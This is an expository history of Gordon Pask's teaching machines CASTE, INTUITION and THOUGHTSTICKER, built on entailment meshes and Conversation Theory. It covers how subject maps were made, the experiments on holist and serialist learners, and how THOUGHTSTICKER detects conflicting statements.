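# Gordon Pask's CASTE and THOUGHTSTICKER: teaching software built on entailment meshes

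## Learning as conversation, and how a subject becomes a map (1950s to 1975)

Gordon Pask (1928–1996) was a British cybernetician who studied how feedback regulates machines, animals and people, and he spent much of his working life building devices that teach. He came to believe that knowledge arises when participants explain topics to each other and reach an agreement that an onlooker could check, a view he called Conversation Theory. From the early 1970s, he and his colleagues built software based on this theory. CASTE (Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment) taught a student from a visible map of a subject, and THOUGHTSTICKER helped an author make such a map. Both programs used an entailment mesh, a network of topics with no fixed top or bottom, in which each topic follows from its neighbours.

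Pask took a degree in natural science at Cambridge in 1952. According to MacTutor's *Andrew Gordon Speedie Pask*, he founded System Research Ltd the next year with Robin McKinnon-Wood. He directed research at the non-profit company for thirty years. Pask's obituary in The Independent lists the United States Air Force, the Ministry of Defence and the Social Science Research Council among the funders of its work on skills, learning styles and decision-making.

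Pask's early teaching machines taught manual skills. Horwood (1993), in *Does interactivity require multimedia?*, dates the design of SAKI, the Self-Adaptive Keyboard Instructor, to 1955. SAKI trained operators of the Hollerith key punch, which made holes in cards for data processing. A digit appeared in a window, a red light showed where its key lay, and the trainee pressed the key. The machine timed each response and kept a running estimate for every key. It showed difficult digits more often, more slowly and with a brighter light, and faded out a digit's light once the trainee had mastered it. Hack Education (2015) quotes Pask arguing in 1958 that difficulty can only mean what a particular trainee finds difficult, and that an average scale would almost certainly fit no one in particular. Pask said SAKI cut training time by 30 to 50 per cent, a figure he called "slightly arcane" but, if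 anything, conservative.

Typing suits this treatment unusually well. Horwood, whose firm distributed SAKI, quotes a reviewer who argued in its favour that touch-typing is a well-defined skill, so the machine can hold an accurate model of what the trainee has to learn. Every mistake also shows at the keys. Thermodynamics suits the treatment less well because a right answer may come from understanding, memory or luck.

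Pask titled his 1972 paper on computer-assisted instruction "Anti-Hodmanship", after the hodman, the labourer who carries bricks to the bricklayer. The comparison is unkind but fairly accurate for much of the automated teaching of the time. That tradition went back to the machines of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, which led every pupil through the same tiny steps. According to Hack Education, designers in this tradition took an error rate above 5 to 10 per cent as a sign that the program needed revision. The machine recorded the pupil's progress through the steps but could not detect whether the pupil had connected them into an understanding of the subject.

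Pask (1976) argued in *Conversation Theory* that the more closely an experiment approaches the stimulus-and-response ideal, with the subject isolated under controlled conditions, the less it reveals about conscious thought, until it reveals almost nothing. He proposed that the learner talk, or do something equivalent, with a partner who takes part in the learning while an observer watches. He acknowledged that the dialogue interferes with progress and that the partner biases it, but he thought these drawbacks no worse than those of a classical experiment.

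### What counts as understanding

Pask used "topic" and "concept" in narrow senses. A topic is a named relation within a subject that a teacher can ask a learner to explain. One example is the efficiency of a heat engine, which relates the work the engine does to the heat it uses. A concept is a procedure in someone's mind that produces or satisfies the topic. Pask meant this nearly literally, and described a concept as a program compiled in a brain. In this sense, having a concept of efficiency means being able to do something, such as work out how efficient a given engine is, rather than storing a definition.

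To understand a topic, a learner must be able to explain it and derive it as well as get the answer. Explaining it means laying out the steps of the procedure as well as running it, and deriving it means showing how it follows from other topics. Pask held that a concept lasts in memory because the learner can rebuild it from other concepts, so a learner who derives a topic also shows why they should still remember it a week later. He drew a testable prediction from this. Within one conversation about one subject, a learner should not forget a topic at all once they have understood it, and their memory of it should hold up fairly well against interference when they move to a different subject.

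Reciting a definition fails on both counts. A student can memorize and repeat "Efficiency is work done divided by heat used" without being able to compute anything, and the definition doesn't show where the topic comes from. Natural language is also ambiguous, so Pask liked to replace talk with a modelling facility, an apparatus on which the student builds a working model. The apparatus runs the model to show whether it behaves as the topic requires.

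Derivation is harder to judge, because somebody has to decide which derivations count. In the interviews that Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky held with children, which Pask regarded as forerunners of his own method, the interviewer decided. Pask considered this a defect, because an outside observer cannot inspect what the interviewer knows and the learner can find it out only by asking questions. The map is meant to let the interviewer and the learner point at the same items, so that either can open a line of enquiry. Pask accepted as valid the objection that whoever draws up the map imposes its headings on a conversation between other people, and he claimed to have answered it only in part.

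### Making the map

To map a subject, an interviewer questions an expositor, usually a subject expert. A program called EXTEND could do the interviewing, but a person still had to supply the expertise. The interviewer asks what a topic relates, then asks the same about each further topic the answer brings up. Pask called this unzipping. It works down from the broadest topic until the expositor marks some topics as primitive and derives them no further.

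Pask's example for this step was efficiency, which an expositor might unzip as

efficiency = work done / heat used = (T_high − T_low) / T_high

where the temperatures are those of the engine's hot source and cold sink. The two ratios agree for an ideal engine. One that takes in 100 joules of heat and does 30 joules of work, running between 500 and 350 kelvin, comes out at 0.3 either way. So a student can reach efficiency from work and heat, or from temperature difference and absolute temperature. The map keeps these alternative derivations apart, as separate bundles of arrows. If the interviewer merged them, the map would wrongly demand all four topics of a student who needs only two.

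Each derivation starts from at least two topics. Ranulph Glanville, a cybernetician who had studied under Pask, writes in *Construct heterarchies* that this is common sense, because one topic cannot yield another without new information, which in a closed set of topics must come from a further topic. Glanville also complains that Pask himself neglected this rule in a technique he described in 1976.

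The next test, which Pask called cyclicity, is the most demanding. The interviewer accepts "T from P and Q" only if the expositor can also derive P from T and Q, and Q from T and P. *Paskian Algebra*, a paper on multi-agent systems, gives the example of deriving "Malta" from "sea" and "island". That derivation alone fails the test, because a mesh forms only when the other topics can be derived too. The derivation of efficiency from work and heat passes, since work is efficiency times heat, and heat is work divided by efficiency. The test matters for memory because a student who forgets one topic in the circle has a way to recover it from the others. Pask treated a mesh that passed as guaranteed to be learnable and memorable.

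In algebra, the reverse derivations follow automatically, which is probably why Pask's main examples came from probability theory and physics. A historian who derives a war from an alliance and an assassination would also have to derive the alliance from the war and the assassination, and it's far from obvious how to do that well. The test doesn't exclude subjects like history, but explaining them in a way that passes it takes much more work.

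A mesh that passes is still awkward to teach from, because its topics lead back to one another and none is a natural end point. The expositor therefore chooses a head topic, the goal of the course, and prunes the mesh by hiding the links that lead back from it. Work and heat sit below efficiency if efficiency is the head, but the expositor can also make work the head and place efficiency and heat below it. In an example from Pask's book, someone applies a general principle repeatedly to obtain a particular topic. The principle is a prerequisite when that topic is the head, but when the principle is the head, the particular topics become examples from which a student can work it out. One interview can thus supply two quite different courses, provided the expositor keeps the full mesh. Pask made sure that pruning removed the return links only from the student's display and did not delete them.

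The pruned mesh needs labels, which Pask called descriptors. The interviewer finds them with the repertory grid, a technique the psychologist George Kelly published in 1955 for discovering the terms in which a person sees things. The interviewer presents three topics and asks for a property that sets one of them apart from the other two. The expositor rates every topic on that property, and they repeat the process with another three topics until no two topics share the same set of ratings. Five yes-or-no properties can separate at most 32 topics, so a map of 35 would need at least six, though Pask also allowed properties with more than two values. A student new to the subject can then pick out any topic by its properties without knowing its technical name.

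Finally, the expositor gives each topic a standard form of valid explanation, which Pask called a behaviour graph. It represents a class of programs, any of which would bring about the relation when run on the modelling facility, so a student can be right without building the expositor's preferred model. Students work from the entailment structure, which is the pruned, labelled mesh with these explanations attached.

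### Two oscillators and one analogy

Efficiency involves a single branch of physics. Pask's example of a mechanical and an electrical oscillator shows what happens when an expositor wants to connect two. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k, displaced by a distance x, obeys

m · d²x/dt² + k · x = 0

if we ignore friction. The charge q in a circuit with inductance L and capacitance C obeys

L · d²q/dt² + q/C = 0

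if we ignore resistance. Both are cases of the equation of simple harmonic motion, d²y/dt² + ω²y = 0, where ω² is k/m for the spring and 1/(LC) for the circuit. Inductance does the job of mass, and 1/C the job of stiffness. A mass of 1 kilogram on a spring of 100 newtons per metre oscillates at 10 radians per second, and so does a circuit of 1 henry and 0.01 farad.

For Pask, an analogy is a relation that states what two topics share and what distinguishes them. Here the two oscillators share an equation but differ in discipline, one belonging to mechanics and the other to electricity. The expositor has to supply both the similarity and the difference. If the expositor declares that the oscillators correspond one to one but names no difference, the correspondence becomes an identity, and the procedure rejects it as inconsistent. The descriptor "discipline" must have one value for the spring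 and another for the circuit, but it takes neither value for the analogy itself because the analogy belongs to neither discipline.

Pask's insistence on a difference also matters in practice. He adopted the Soviet psychologist Lev Landa's view that nobody can teach logic on its own, only logic applied to a subject such as grammar or engineering. By the same reasoning, a student can't build a bare equation but can build a model of a spring or a circuit. Each model needs its own modelling facility, and the analogy links the two. A student who understands the spring, the analogy and the difference in discipline can use that knowledge to learn about the circuit. Pask also proposed that the speed of learning depends materially on how many analogies a learner can appreciate. Analogies can also hold between other analogies, a pattern he found very common in physical science.

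The resulting map shows how one expositor understands oscillators or engines, and Pask was careful to call what it depicts a thesis. The expositor chose the head topic, where to stop deriving, the descriptors and what would count as an explanation. A second physicist might derive both oscillators from the conservation of energy and draw a map with almost none of the same arrows. The tests also miss ordinary errors. An expositor who inverted efficiency, defining it as heat used divided by work done, could still recover each term from the other two, and the derivation would pass. A student's "correct" explanation is therefore correct by that expositor's standards. Pask accepted this and described his theory as explicitly relativistic, meaning that its measurements hold relative to a particular conversation about a particular map. He also gave students some room to respond, since CASTE could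 call up EXTEND whenever they wanted to take the expert's role and add their own topics.

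## CASTE: a teaching machine built around the map (1972 to 1976)

CASTE displayed the map to the student on a board, with coloured lamps at every topic to show the student's progress. A slide projector displayed examples, a console recorded how sure the student felt of an answer, and a modelling facility let the student build models. A computer applied the rules about when the student could move on.

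Bernard Scott, Pask's colleague at System Research, writes that the two of them developed CASTE. Monoskop's *Gordon Pask* lists their paper, "CASTE: A System for Exhibiting Learning Strategies and Regulating Uncertainties", under January 1973. The title suggests a research instrument at least as much as a teaching machine, and Pask used CASTE as both. At first a time-shared PDP-10, a large computer reached by modem, ran the rules. By the time Pask wrote *Conversation Theory*, an LSI-2 minicomputer with 16k of memory ran them in the laboratory.

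Schools had neither the room nor the money for this equipment, so the group built a portable version, INTUITION (short for Individual Tuition System), and took it to schools and colleges. Pask's maps ranged from about 60 nodes for heat engines to 500 for statistics. For INTUITION, the group wired the map into separate panels of 30 or 35 topics. A student chose a topic by pushing a plug into its socket, whereas a CASTE student dialled the values of its descriptors. The main course taught probability. Its modelling facility, STATLAB, was a small statistics laboratory with boxes for experiments on conditional probability and a tape recorder that supplied random results. Pask admitted that the operating rules look burdensome on paper, but he presented the system to students as a "learning game" and thought they picked up the rules easily enough by playing.

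### From explore to understood

Suppose a student on INTUITION wants to learn about conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. The student begins by exploring the topic, which commits them to nothing. They put a plug in the topic's socket to bring up slides with examples and counterexamples of the topic's descriptors, such as "real" as opposed to "abstract".

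Next the student chooses an aim, the topic to work towards. Early users often chose one by its place on the board, saying things like "it's at the top" or "it's the next one up". Richer slides led students to explore five to ten times as much, but some still could not describe what they were aiming for, so Pask added a test. For a topic described as "real" and "structural", for example, a card offers four objects or situations, only one of which fits both descriptions. The student presses buttons to divide their belief among the four, and meters show the result. The machine accepts the aim only if the student's Shuford score, a mark based on how much belief they placed on the correct answer, exceeds 0.8. Otherwise the student goes back to exploring. A lucky guess is not enough, because a student who is guessing has no reason to put most of their belief on one answer.

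Once an aim is set, the lamps show which topics the student may tackle. The student picks one as a goal, and the machine allows it only if the student understands the topics below it on at least one route. For example, if conditional probability derives from the probability of a single event and the probability of two events together, the student must understand both first. Students who already know a lower topic can save time by explaining it immediately, but they must also say how they derived it and explain the topics it depends on.

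The student then works on the goal, using demonstration cards that fit over STATLAB and have instructions for building a model. Afterwards, the student must explain the relation by building a model that runs and produces it. The system records which demonstrations the student has called up, so it can reject a copy. If the explanation fails, a checklist device sends the student back to try again. It's less clear that the system could catch a student who altered a demonstration slightly without understanding why it worked.

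Once the model passes, the topic's lamp changes to understood. The model supplies the explanation, and the student's route through the map supplies the derivation. Pask thought it crucial that the student, as well as the experimenter, could see the lamps throughout. The sequence of lamps records how the student went about learning, which an end-of-lesson score cannot show.

### Who converses with whom

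CASTE seems an odd fit with a theory about participants who explain topics to each other, since the student sits at the board alone. Pask gave two accounts of who is conversing. In *Conversation Theory*, he describes a conversation between the student and the program that applies the rules. But in *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, Pask (1976) describes the machine as a participant through which the student "talks to himself". On this account, the conversation is between two roles in the student's own mind, rather than between the student and the machine.

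Pask could say this because he defined a participant as an organised set of stable concepts, so that one brain can hold two participants and a group of brains can hold one. Someone who proposes an explanation and then argues themselves out of it is conversing in this sense. On this account, the machine has much less to do, because it needs no grasp of probability and only has to hold the student to the rules. The account is hard to test, because an observer sees one person pushing plugs into a board and has no obvious way to record the two roles separately. Pask conceded that a critic could fairly call CASTE's conversations "oddly stilted ones".

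TEACHBACK brings back a second person, a neutral tutor. The learner teaches the subject to the tutor, who asks for an explanation and a derivation of each topic. The method is more flexible than CASTE because the learner can explain in words, but a session can last only about an hour and a half. It also suits small subjects best, and Pask found it impracticable for a subject as large as probability theory because the tutor has to remember much of the map.

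To test whether requiring understanding mattered, Pask and Scott compared TEACHBACK with an imitation that followed the same procedure but asked only for correct answers. Sixteen students learned to classify the Clobbits, a family of imaginary animals. Based on the individual scores in *Conversation Theory*, the average for the eight who taught back rose from 20.4 out of 30 in the first session to 28.5 in the second, while the average for the eight who went through the imitation fell from 22.8 to 16.1. Some of the difference may come from extra practice at explaining, although Pask would probably have replied that TEACHBACK was meant to provide that practice.

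### Holists and serialists

CASTE's records showed two ways of working through a map. A serialist works on one goal at a time and moves on only when certain of it. A holist keeps several goals open under a more distant aim and gathers information from many topics at once. Holists tend to have beliefs, often correct ones, about topics they haven't reached yet, while serialists know little about topics ahead of them.

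Serialists and holists talk differently in TEACHBACK. Pask gives "Do Gandlers have sprongs?" as a typical serialist question about another imaginary family, the Gandlemullers. A holist is more likely to compare how many kinds of animal have mounds on their bodies. Some holists invent entire descriptions. One explained that the first kinds to be discovered were gentle and that the aggressive ones, found later, had fewer mounds. The material did not mention gentleness or order of discovery, but the story marked real differences between the animals and helped the student tell them apart.

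Pask's evidence that students differ in this way is fairly strong. Some of it comes from the Spy Ring History test, in which students memorise five lists of which spies could contact which others between 1880 and 1900. They then answer detailed questions, such as how many paths led from Abel to Boris in 1890, and broad ones, such as what went wrong around 1885. Pask scored students by subtracting a measure of their success on the broad questions from a measure of their success on the detailed ones. Of the 23 students who took the test and later used INTUITION, the 13 who worked as serialists had scored between 0.35 and 0.95, and the 10 who worked as holists had scored between −0.69 and 0.10. But Pask's group advised some INTUITION students on strategy after testing them, which may explain part of the match between test scores and strategies.

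Pask thought that the machine also sharpened the division, because its strict demand for understanding pushed students to one extreme or the other, and that they then stuck with their strategy even when they couldn't carry it out. Students who could work either way settled into one pattern after about a dozen topics. In ordinary study he saw only a difference of degree, and he used different names for the learners. Comprehension learners readily form an overall picture but may be unable to apply it. Operation learners pick up rules and details but may not see how they fit together. Versatile students form the overall picture and also pick up the rules and details.

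Each tendency has a characteristic error. Pask called one globetrotting, which means relying on empty analogies or misreading sound ones. His example is a student who says that a termites' nest is like an ant hill and an ant hill is like a city, but cannot say what the three have in common. The other, improvidence, is the failure to use a good analogy. An improvident student who has mastered the electrical oscillator still learns the mechanical one from scratch, even after seeing the equation they share. In the Spy Ring data, globetrotting errors correlated with comprehension scores at only 0.30, and improvidence errors with operation scores at only 0.26, though Pask found stronger correlations among students who made more mistakes.

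### Whether matched teaching helps

Pask claimed that teachers should adapt to differences between students, which requires more evidence than the differences themselves. In his experiment, the 16 students who had learned about Clobbits went on to learn about Gandlemullers from a programmed text, which leads the reader through a subject in small steps. Half received a version that matched their learning strategy, and half received one that did not. In the scores Pask printed, the matched students averaged 29.5 out of 30, and none scored below 28. The mismatched students averaged about 13.7, and none scored above 21. Serialists did much worse than holists with a mismatched text. They scored between 7 and 9 on the holist version, while holists scored between 16 and 21 on the serialist version.

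Pask and Scott also compared ways of teaching probability theory on CASTE. Eight students taught by a fixed strategy that matched their own averaged 61 per cent, and eight taught by the opposite strategy averaged 31.5 per cent. Ten more, who learned freely, averaged 52.2 per cent, though their scores varied widely. The free learners' average was much closer to the matched group's than to the mismatched group's, so if the groups were comparable, mismatched teaching lowered scores more than matched teaching raised them.

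Another ten students averaged 96. CASTE required them to understand every topic, recommended strategies suited to each student and kept their uncertainty within limits. They averaged 35 points more than the matched group, a larger gap than the one between the matched and mismatched groups. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from matching.

The largest of these studies, in *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, took 62 students from two polytechnics through 20 to 24 hours of work each. In a free-learning session, students looked up information on cards or slides and stated why they wanted each item. Comprehension learners grouped about three cards at a time and operation learners fewer than two. The students then learned two further subjects from programmed texts, one in a matched version and the other in a mismatched version. The subjects were the Gandlemullers,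 the operon (a cluster of genes that a bacterium switches on and off together) and probabilistic inference. These are the average percentage scores on the later tests, as Pask printed them:

| Group and text | Type of learner | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, Gandlemullers | Operation | 90.9 | 33.0 |
| Group 1, Gandlemullers | Comprehension | 91.0 | 45.6 |
| Group 1, operon | Operation | 90.8 | 34.9 |
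| Group 1, operon | Comprehension | 47.0 | 90.0 |
| Group 2, operon | Operation | 92.0 | 35.3 |
| Group 2, operon | Comprehension | 92.9 | 38.8 |
| Group 2, probabilistic inference | Operation | 98.0 | 32.8 |
| Group 2, probabilistic inference | Comprehension | 93.7 | 43.0 |

One row contradicts Pask's statement that every student did better with the matched text. He or the printer probably swapped the two figures, and *Conversation Theory* repeats the error. There is a second error in the row with the average of 98.0. Pask gives it a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 20.1, but eight scores that average 98 out of a possible 100 cannot have a standard deviation much above 5.

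Each student took both kinds of text, so differences in ability can't explain the gap. Better writing in one version can't explain it either, because the comprehension learners did best with one version and the operation learners with the other. But each average rests on only six to nine students, and the same research group classified the students, prepared both versions and scored the answers. The texts were also opposite extremes. Ordinary lessons mix overview with detail, so switching between two ordinary teachers probably wouldn't change a student's score by 50 points.

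Matching also requires the teacher to know which strategy suits the student, and the student may not know. Pask distinguished a student's disposition to adopt a strategy from their competence in carrying it out. He found that students who were better at holist learning often felt they ought to work serially, because schools arrange material that way and most examinations reward it. They might learn astrology efficiently in their own time but struggle with computer science in class.

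Barbour (1993), in *Learning Strategies*, a doctoral thesis from New Zealand, met a version of this problem. He gave school students a questionnaire about how they preferred to learn, then tracked how they worked on the BBC Domesday System, a computer library of maps, pictures and data. The students differed in both preferences and behaviour, but the two were only very weakly correlated. The differences support Pask's view that people learn in different ways, but the weak correlation means that a teacher could not safely match lessons to questionnaire answers. Barbour then turned from his classroom data to philosophical argument and concluded that whether matching helps is undecidable, so his thesis neither confirms Pask's scores nor overturns them. He also concluded that a computer cannot contribute to a conversation as a person does, which weakens Pask's position less if the student was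 conversing with himself rather than with the machine.

The case for demanding understanding doesn't depend on sorting students into types. In the 62-student study, Pask expressed scores after TEACHBACK as a percentage of scores before it. Group averages ranged from 84 to 116 per cent with the real method and from 38 to 71 per cent with the imitation. Pask reports that every student did better with the real method.

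INTUITION produced a similar result. Eleven A-level students who had to explain each topic by building a model averaged 96.5 per cent on a written test, while two groups of ten who had only to pass multiple-choice questions averaged 67.7 and 67.0. The students who had to explain also took less time, 9.3 minutes a topic compared with more than 12 for the others. However, they may not be typical of the 56 students who used INTUITION, because all eleven came from the grammar school whose timetable interfered least with the machine. One multiple-choice group had the full map and the other had a map without its analogies, yet their scores and speeds were almost the same. This is a difficulty for Pask, because removing the analogies should have slowed students more if analogies speed up learning as much as he believed. But students who are not required to understand a topic may not use its analogies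 anyway.

Pask also tried to make students more versatile, which would reduce the need for matching. In a classroom trial without the machines, 24 students read extracts from writers such as Jung and Wittgenstein, drew maps linking 35 topics and sat an examination. After training in how to derive topics and how to spot globetrotting, they repeated the exercise with new texts. On average, their examination scores rose and their maps became better connected, while about a dozen paid volunteers who studied without the training did not improve. Eight of the 24 did well both times and had little room to improve. Three who leaned towards operation learning and had low versatility scores did worse after the training, and their second maps were split into small, separate pieces.

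## THOUGHTSTICKER: software that questions the author (1976 to 1987)

CASTE could not teach a subject until somebody had mapped it, and mapping was slow. Once CASTE was running well, Pask and his colleagues conceived THOUGHTSTICKER, a program to help build the maps. An author types a statement about the subject and picks out its topics. The program compares these with the topics of every earlier statement and questions the author if the new statement seems to conflict with an old one.

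Much of what we know about THOUGHTSTICKER comes from Paul Pangaro, an American software designer who met Pask at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1976 and later rebuilt the program. Sources disagree about when the first version appeared. Pangaro's doctoral thesis, *An Examination and Confirmation of a Macro Theory of Conversations* (1987), dates it to the late 1970s. Others say about 1976, the year of the book that Pangaro cites for it.

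### From a basement to a Lisp machine

The first version ran in the basement of Pask's house in Richmond upon Thames. The program filled the minicomputer's memory, leaving no room for the text of a course. According to Pangaro's memoir of the project, *THOUGHTSTICKER* (2001), the builders instead printed the text on paper, clipped it to boards and put the boards in a row of cubbyholes with a lamp above each. When a lamp came on, the user pulled out the clipboard below it and read. The map appeared on graphics displays that an MIT laboratory no longer wanted. A bug added stray lines to the drawings, but Pask maintained that it was a feature.

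Robert Newton of System Research wrote the program and its language, LISPN. LISPN was a variant of Lisp, a language popular in artificial intelligence, but it lacked the lambda operator that Lisp programmers use to define functions. Pask insisted on leaving the operator out, partly to show disdain for the mathematics behind it. The result was original, but it could run only in that basement.

Robin McKinnon-Wood, Pask's co-founder, fitted the basic operations into about six pages of BASIC for a microcomputer in 1978–79. His program, MTHSTR, detected only some kinds of conflict. Psychologists at the Admiralty then paid for a larger version in Pascal, called TSTIK, with about twenty commands. The contractors did not know Pask's theory, and the Admiralty lost the program when its computing system became obsolete. Pangaro rewrote and expanded MTHSTR for the Apple II as Apple CASTE, in which students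 read English sentences that the author had attached to the map. At Concordia University in Montreal, Pask's group developed Apple CASTE into C/CASTE, which added slide projectors and extra screens.

The most capable version ran on a Symbolics 3600, a computer designed for Lisp, which arrived at Pangaro's company in Washington in April 1983. Jeffrey Nicoll wrote most of the code, including all the core algorithms. According to the thesis, development took 18 months, which would put its completion in late 1984, but the memoir gives the date as 1985.

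By this time "CASTE" referred mainly to the tutoring rules of a single system, and "THOUGHTSTICKER" to its map of the subject. Neither half was much use alone, because the rules needed a map to work on and a demonstration of the map usually included some tutoring.

### Which statements conflict

THOUGHTSTICKER stores most statements as coherences, which are groups of topics that pass Pask's cyclicity test, meaning that an author can produce each topic from all the others together. The user manual that Pangaro attached to his thesis gives the example of "hungry cats", "eat" and "mice", where any two topics should lead an author to the third.

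Coherence is a central idea of Lp, Pask's "protologic", which is a set of rules for how topics combine, conflict and separate. The L stands for any language in which people can question and command as well as describe, including gesture and dance. The p stands for "proto", because Pask thought all such languages rest on these rules.

In a recorded demonstration, a user called GP typed "The color of the sky is blue" and named "color", "sky" and "blue" as its topics. The program stored the sentence without parsing it, and from then on worked only with the group {color, sky, blue}. It did not check whether the group was a coherence, a judgement Pangaro leaves to the author. This one is doubtful, because "color" and "blue" could just as well produce the sea.

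When an author enters another group, the program looks for topics it shares with the earlier ones. Here are the five cases that Pangaro lists, with simple examples to set against GP's group:

| Overlap | New group | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | {cat, eat, mouse} | Accepts it as unrelated |
| One topic | {sky, cloud, rain} | Accepts it, with "sky" now belonging to two groups |
| All but one | {color, sky, red} | Warns of a conflict |
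| Subset | {color, sky, blue, noon} | Raises the question of whether the smaller group's idea is part of the larger one's |
| Complete | {color, sky, blue} | Raises the question of whether the author means the same idea or a new one |

The third case is the Rule of Genoa, under which two coherences may conflict when each has only one topic that the other lacks. Pask named it after the home city of Vittorio Midoro, whose question about how to draw analogies and coherences in one diagram led Pask to the rule. For example, if "color", "sky" and "blue" form one coherence and "color", "sky" and "red" form another, then "color" and "sky" together produce both "blue" and "red", and nothing in the map determines which one an author or student should get. Pangaro treats "contradiction" and "ambiguity" as two names for this situation.

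The rule's usefulness depends on the quality of the coherences it compares. "Paris is a city in France" and "Lyon is a city in France" are both true, but an author who stores them as {city, France, Paris} and {city, France, Lyon} will get a warning. The warning has some value, because "city" and "France" do not produce either "Paris" or "Lyon", so the author should not have called the groups coherent. The opposite error is harder to excuse, because the program would treat "The color of the sky is not blue" as a possible duplicate of GP's sentence, which it denies, just because both have the same three topics.

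### Blue sky, red sky

A second user, RG, then typed "The color of the sky is red". The program recognised "color" and "sky" from GP's statement, added "red" as a new topic and reported a possible conflict. RG chose to keep GP's statement, and the program went through ways of reconciling the two statements.

The program first asked whether "blue" and "red" were synonyms, a question that would help an author who had called one topic "goals" in one place and "purposes" in another. RG said no. It next asked whether "color" meant something different in each statement, and then whether "sky" did. If RG had said yes to either, the program would have split that topic in two and linked the halves by an analogy. RG said no to both. Finally, it asked whether RG wanted to add any topics. RG added "Mars" and changed the sentence to "The color of the sky is red on Mars", which the program accepted.

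In the Symbolics version, an author could also merge the two statements into one that contained all their topics, or rewrite both. An author could mark a statement as "not accepted" in their own context, which left it intact for everyone else, or leave the conflict alone. Pangaro points out that artists use contradiction on purpose, although he thought teaching material should be consistent.

With "Mars" added, the two groups are {color, sky, blue} and {color, sky, red, Mars}, which still share two topics. The first has one topic left over and the second has two, a pattern missing from the list of five cases. Later in the thesis, Pangaro calls this pattern "partial Genoa" and counts it as a conflict. Dik Gregory of the Admiralty described such cases as "ambiguously ambiguous" because it is unclear which topics are being confused. Here "blue" could conflict with "red" or with "Mars".

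So the program accepted a statement that would still count as conflicting under the thesis's definition. A person can see that "Mars" resolves the conflict because Mars is another planet with its own sky, but the program registered only a fourth word, and "Tuesday" would have produced the same pattern of overlap. Adding "Earth" to GP's statement wouldn't help either, because the groups would still have "color" and "sky" in common.

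The program had already offered RG a better solution. If RG had said that "sky" differed between the statements, the author could have divided it into Earth's sky and the Martian sky. The groups would then have shared only "color", which the rule allows.

### Suggesting what to say next

THOUGHTSTICKER could also propose groups of topics that no author had yet connected, an operation called saturation. The author could write a statement for a suggested group, modify the group or reject it. Pangaro compares this to a conversational partner who asks how two things you have mentioned relate to a third.

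Most combinations are useless, and a map of 35 topics, the size of the larger INTUITION panels, contains 6,545 possible groups of three. Pangaro describes three ways to narrow the choice. The program discards any group that would conflict with an existing one. The author can also restrict suggestions to one area of the map by choosing a few topics and having the program gather their neighbours, then the neighbours' neighbours, as far out as the author likes. Finally, the author can require a particular topic in every suggestion, or rule out combinations they have nothing to say about.

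If every statement has three topics, the first filter, the Rule of Genoa, allows any pair of topics to appear together only once. Thirty-five topics form 595 pairs and each statement uses three, so the map can hold at most 198 statements without conflict. The filter doesn't remove nonsense. {Mars, cat, rain} conflicts with none of the groups above, but few authors would know what to do with it. Pangaro thought an occasional odd combination might start a new idea. He reports that the three methods together made authoring effective, but he gives no measurements.

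### Topics that attract and repel

In all these versions, the program finds conflicts by examining the entire map from outside. Pask meant Lp to describe processes in a mind, where nothing can do that. In his thesis, Pangaro set out to show that conflict could emerge from the topics' effects on one another. He began with a simulation on a Commodore PET home computer in 1981 and rewrote it for the Symbolics machine in 1983.

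The simulation places topics at random on a screen and lets them move. Topics in the same coherence attract each other, to show that they belong together, but repel each other at close range, to show that they are distinct. Topics that share no coherence exert no force on each other. If two topics come to rest in the same place, Pangaro counts them as indistinguishable, and so in conflict.

In the appendix of his thesis, Pangaro seems to have swapped the labels on the equations for attraction and repulsion. They make attraction proportional to D^−k and repulsion to D^k, where D is the distance between two topics and k lies between 1 and 2. Close topics would then collapse together and distant ones would fly apart, the opposite of what he describes. With the labels exchanged and the two forces equally weighted, a pair of topics settles one unit apart.

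Pangaro tested seven pairs of coherences, using letters for topics:

| Case | Coherences | Type of overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (t p d), (t p e) | All but one | d and e coincide |
| II | (t p q d), (t p q e) | All but one | d and e coincide |
| III | (t p q r d), (t p q r e) | All but one | d and e coincide |
| IV | (t p r q), (t p r) | Subset | No topics coincide |
| V | (t p q d), (t p r) | Partial | r ends close to d or to q, or no topics overlap |
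| VI | (t p r e f), (t p q d) | Partial | d and q each end close to one of r, e and f |
| VII | (t p q d), (t p r e) | Partial | d coincides with e and q with r, or d with r and q with e |

Cases I to III are the Rule of Genoa. Pangaro reports that the two odd topics coincided in every trial, but he doesn't say how many trials he ran. In case I, they may coincide because t and p act on d exactly as they act on e, and no force keeps d and e apart. But d and e could also settle on opposite sides of the line between t and p, each at its preferred distance from both. The rules as Pangaro describes them don't explain why this would never happen.

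Case IV is less informative than he suggests. He took the lack of overlap as support for the view that a topic's character depends partly on the size of the coherence it belongs to. But all four topics belong to the larger coherence, so every pair repels at close range, and no two could have coincided whether or not that view is true of topics in a mind.

Case V has the same form as the blue sky and the red sky on Mars. The conflict did not always show in this case, because r sometimes ended up near neither d nor q. Pangaro blamed the flat screen, on which topics can block one another. He found that this happened less often when he gave the topics more energy, and he expected a calculation in more dimensions to remove the problem. But extra dimensions could also hide conflicts. In three dimensions, the d and e of case I could each settle anywhere on a circle around the line between t and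 p, with nothing to bring them together.

Case VI has a smaller problem. Pangaro lists six outcomes, but one of them appears twice.

Case VII conflicts with one of Pangaro's own examples. He begins with two statements, that the US Army Research Institute (ARI) is examining CASTE for training and that it uses PLATO, a rival teaching system, for training. The groups {ARI, CASTE, Training} and {ARI, PLATO, Training} break the Rule of Genoa, and CASTE and PLATO merge on the screen. He writes that further distinctions would eliminate the contradiction, and adds "Pask" to the first group and "CDC", the company behind PLATO, to the second. The new groups still share "ARI" and "Training", and each has two other topics, just as in case VII, where the simulation merged both pairs of unshared topics.

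The web copy and the scanned original use the same notation for case VII, so a copying error does not explain the discrepancy. A menu in the scan lists a second version of this example among the simulation's test groups, with "Off the shelf Training" grouped with PLATO and "Developing Training Prototypes" with CASTE. These groups share only "ARI", so they don't conflict. Pangaro may have had this version in mind. If so, he resolved the conflict by splitting a shared topic, as RG could have done with the sky.

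### What a simulation can confirm

Pangaro concluded that his simulation gave Lp its first independent, empirical confirmation and supported Conversation Theory as a model of the mind. This conclusion is too strong, because the simulation contains no evidence from people. He also designed attraction to represent coherence and repulsion to represent distinction, so some agreement with Lp was likely.

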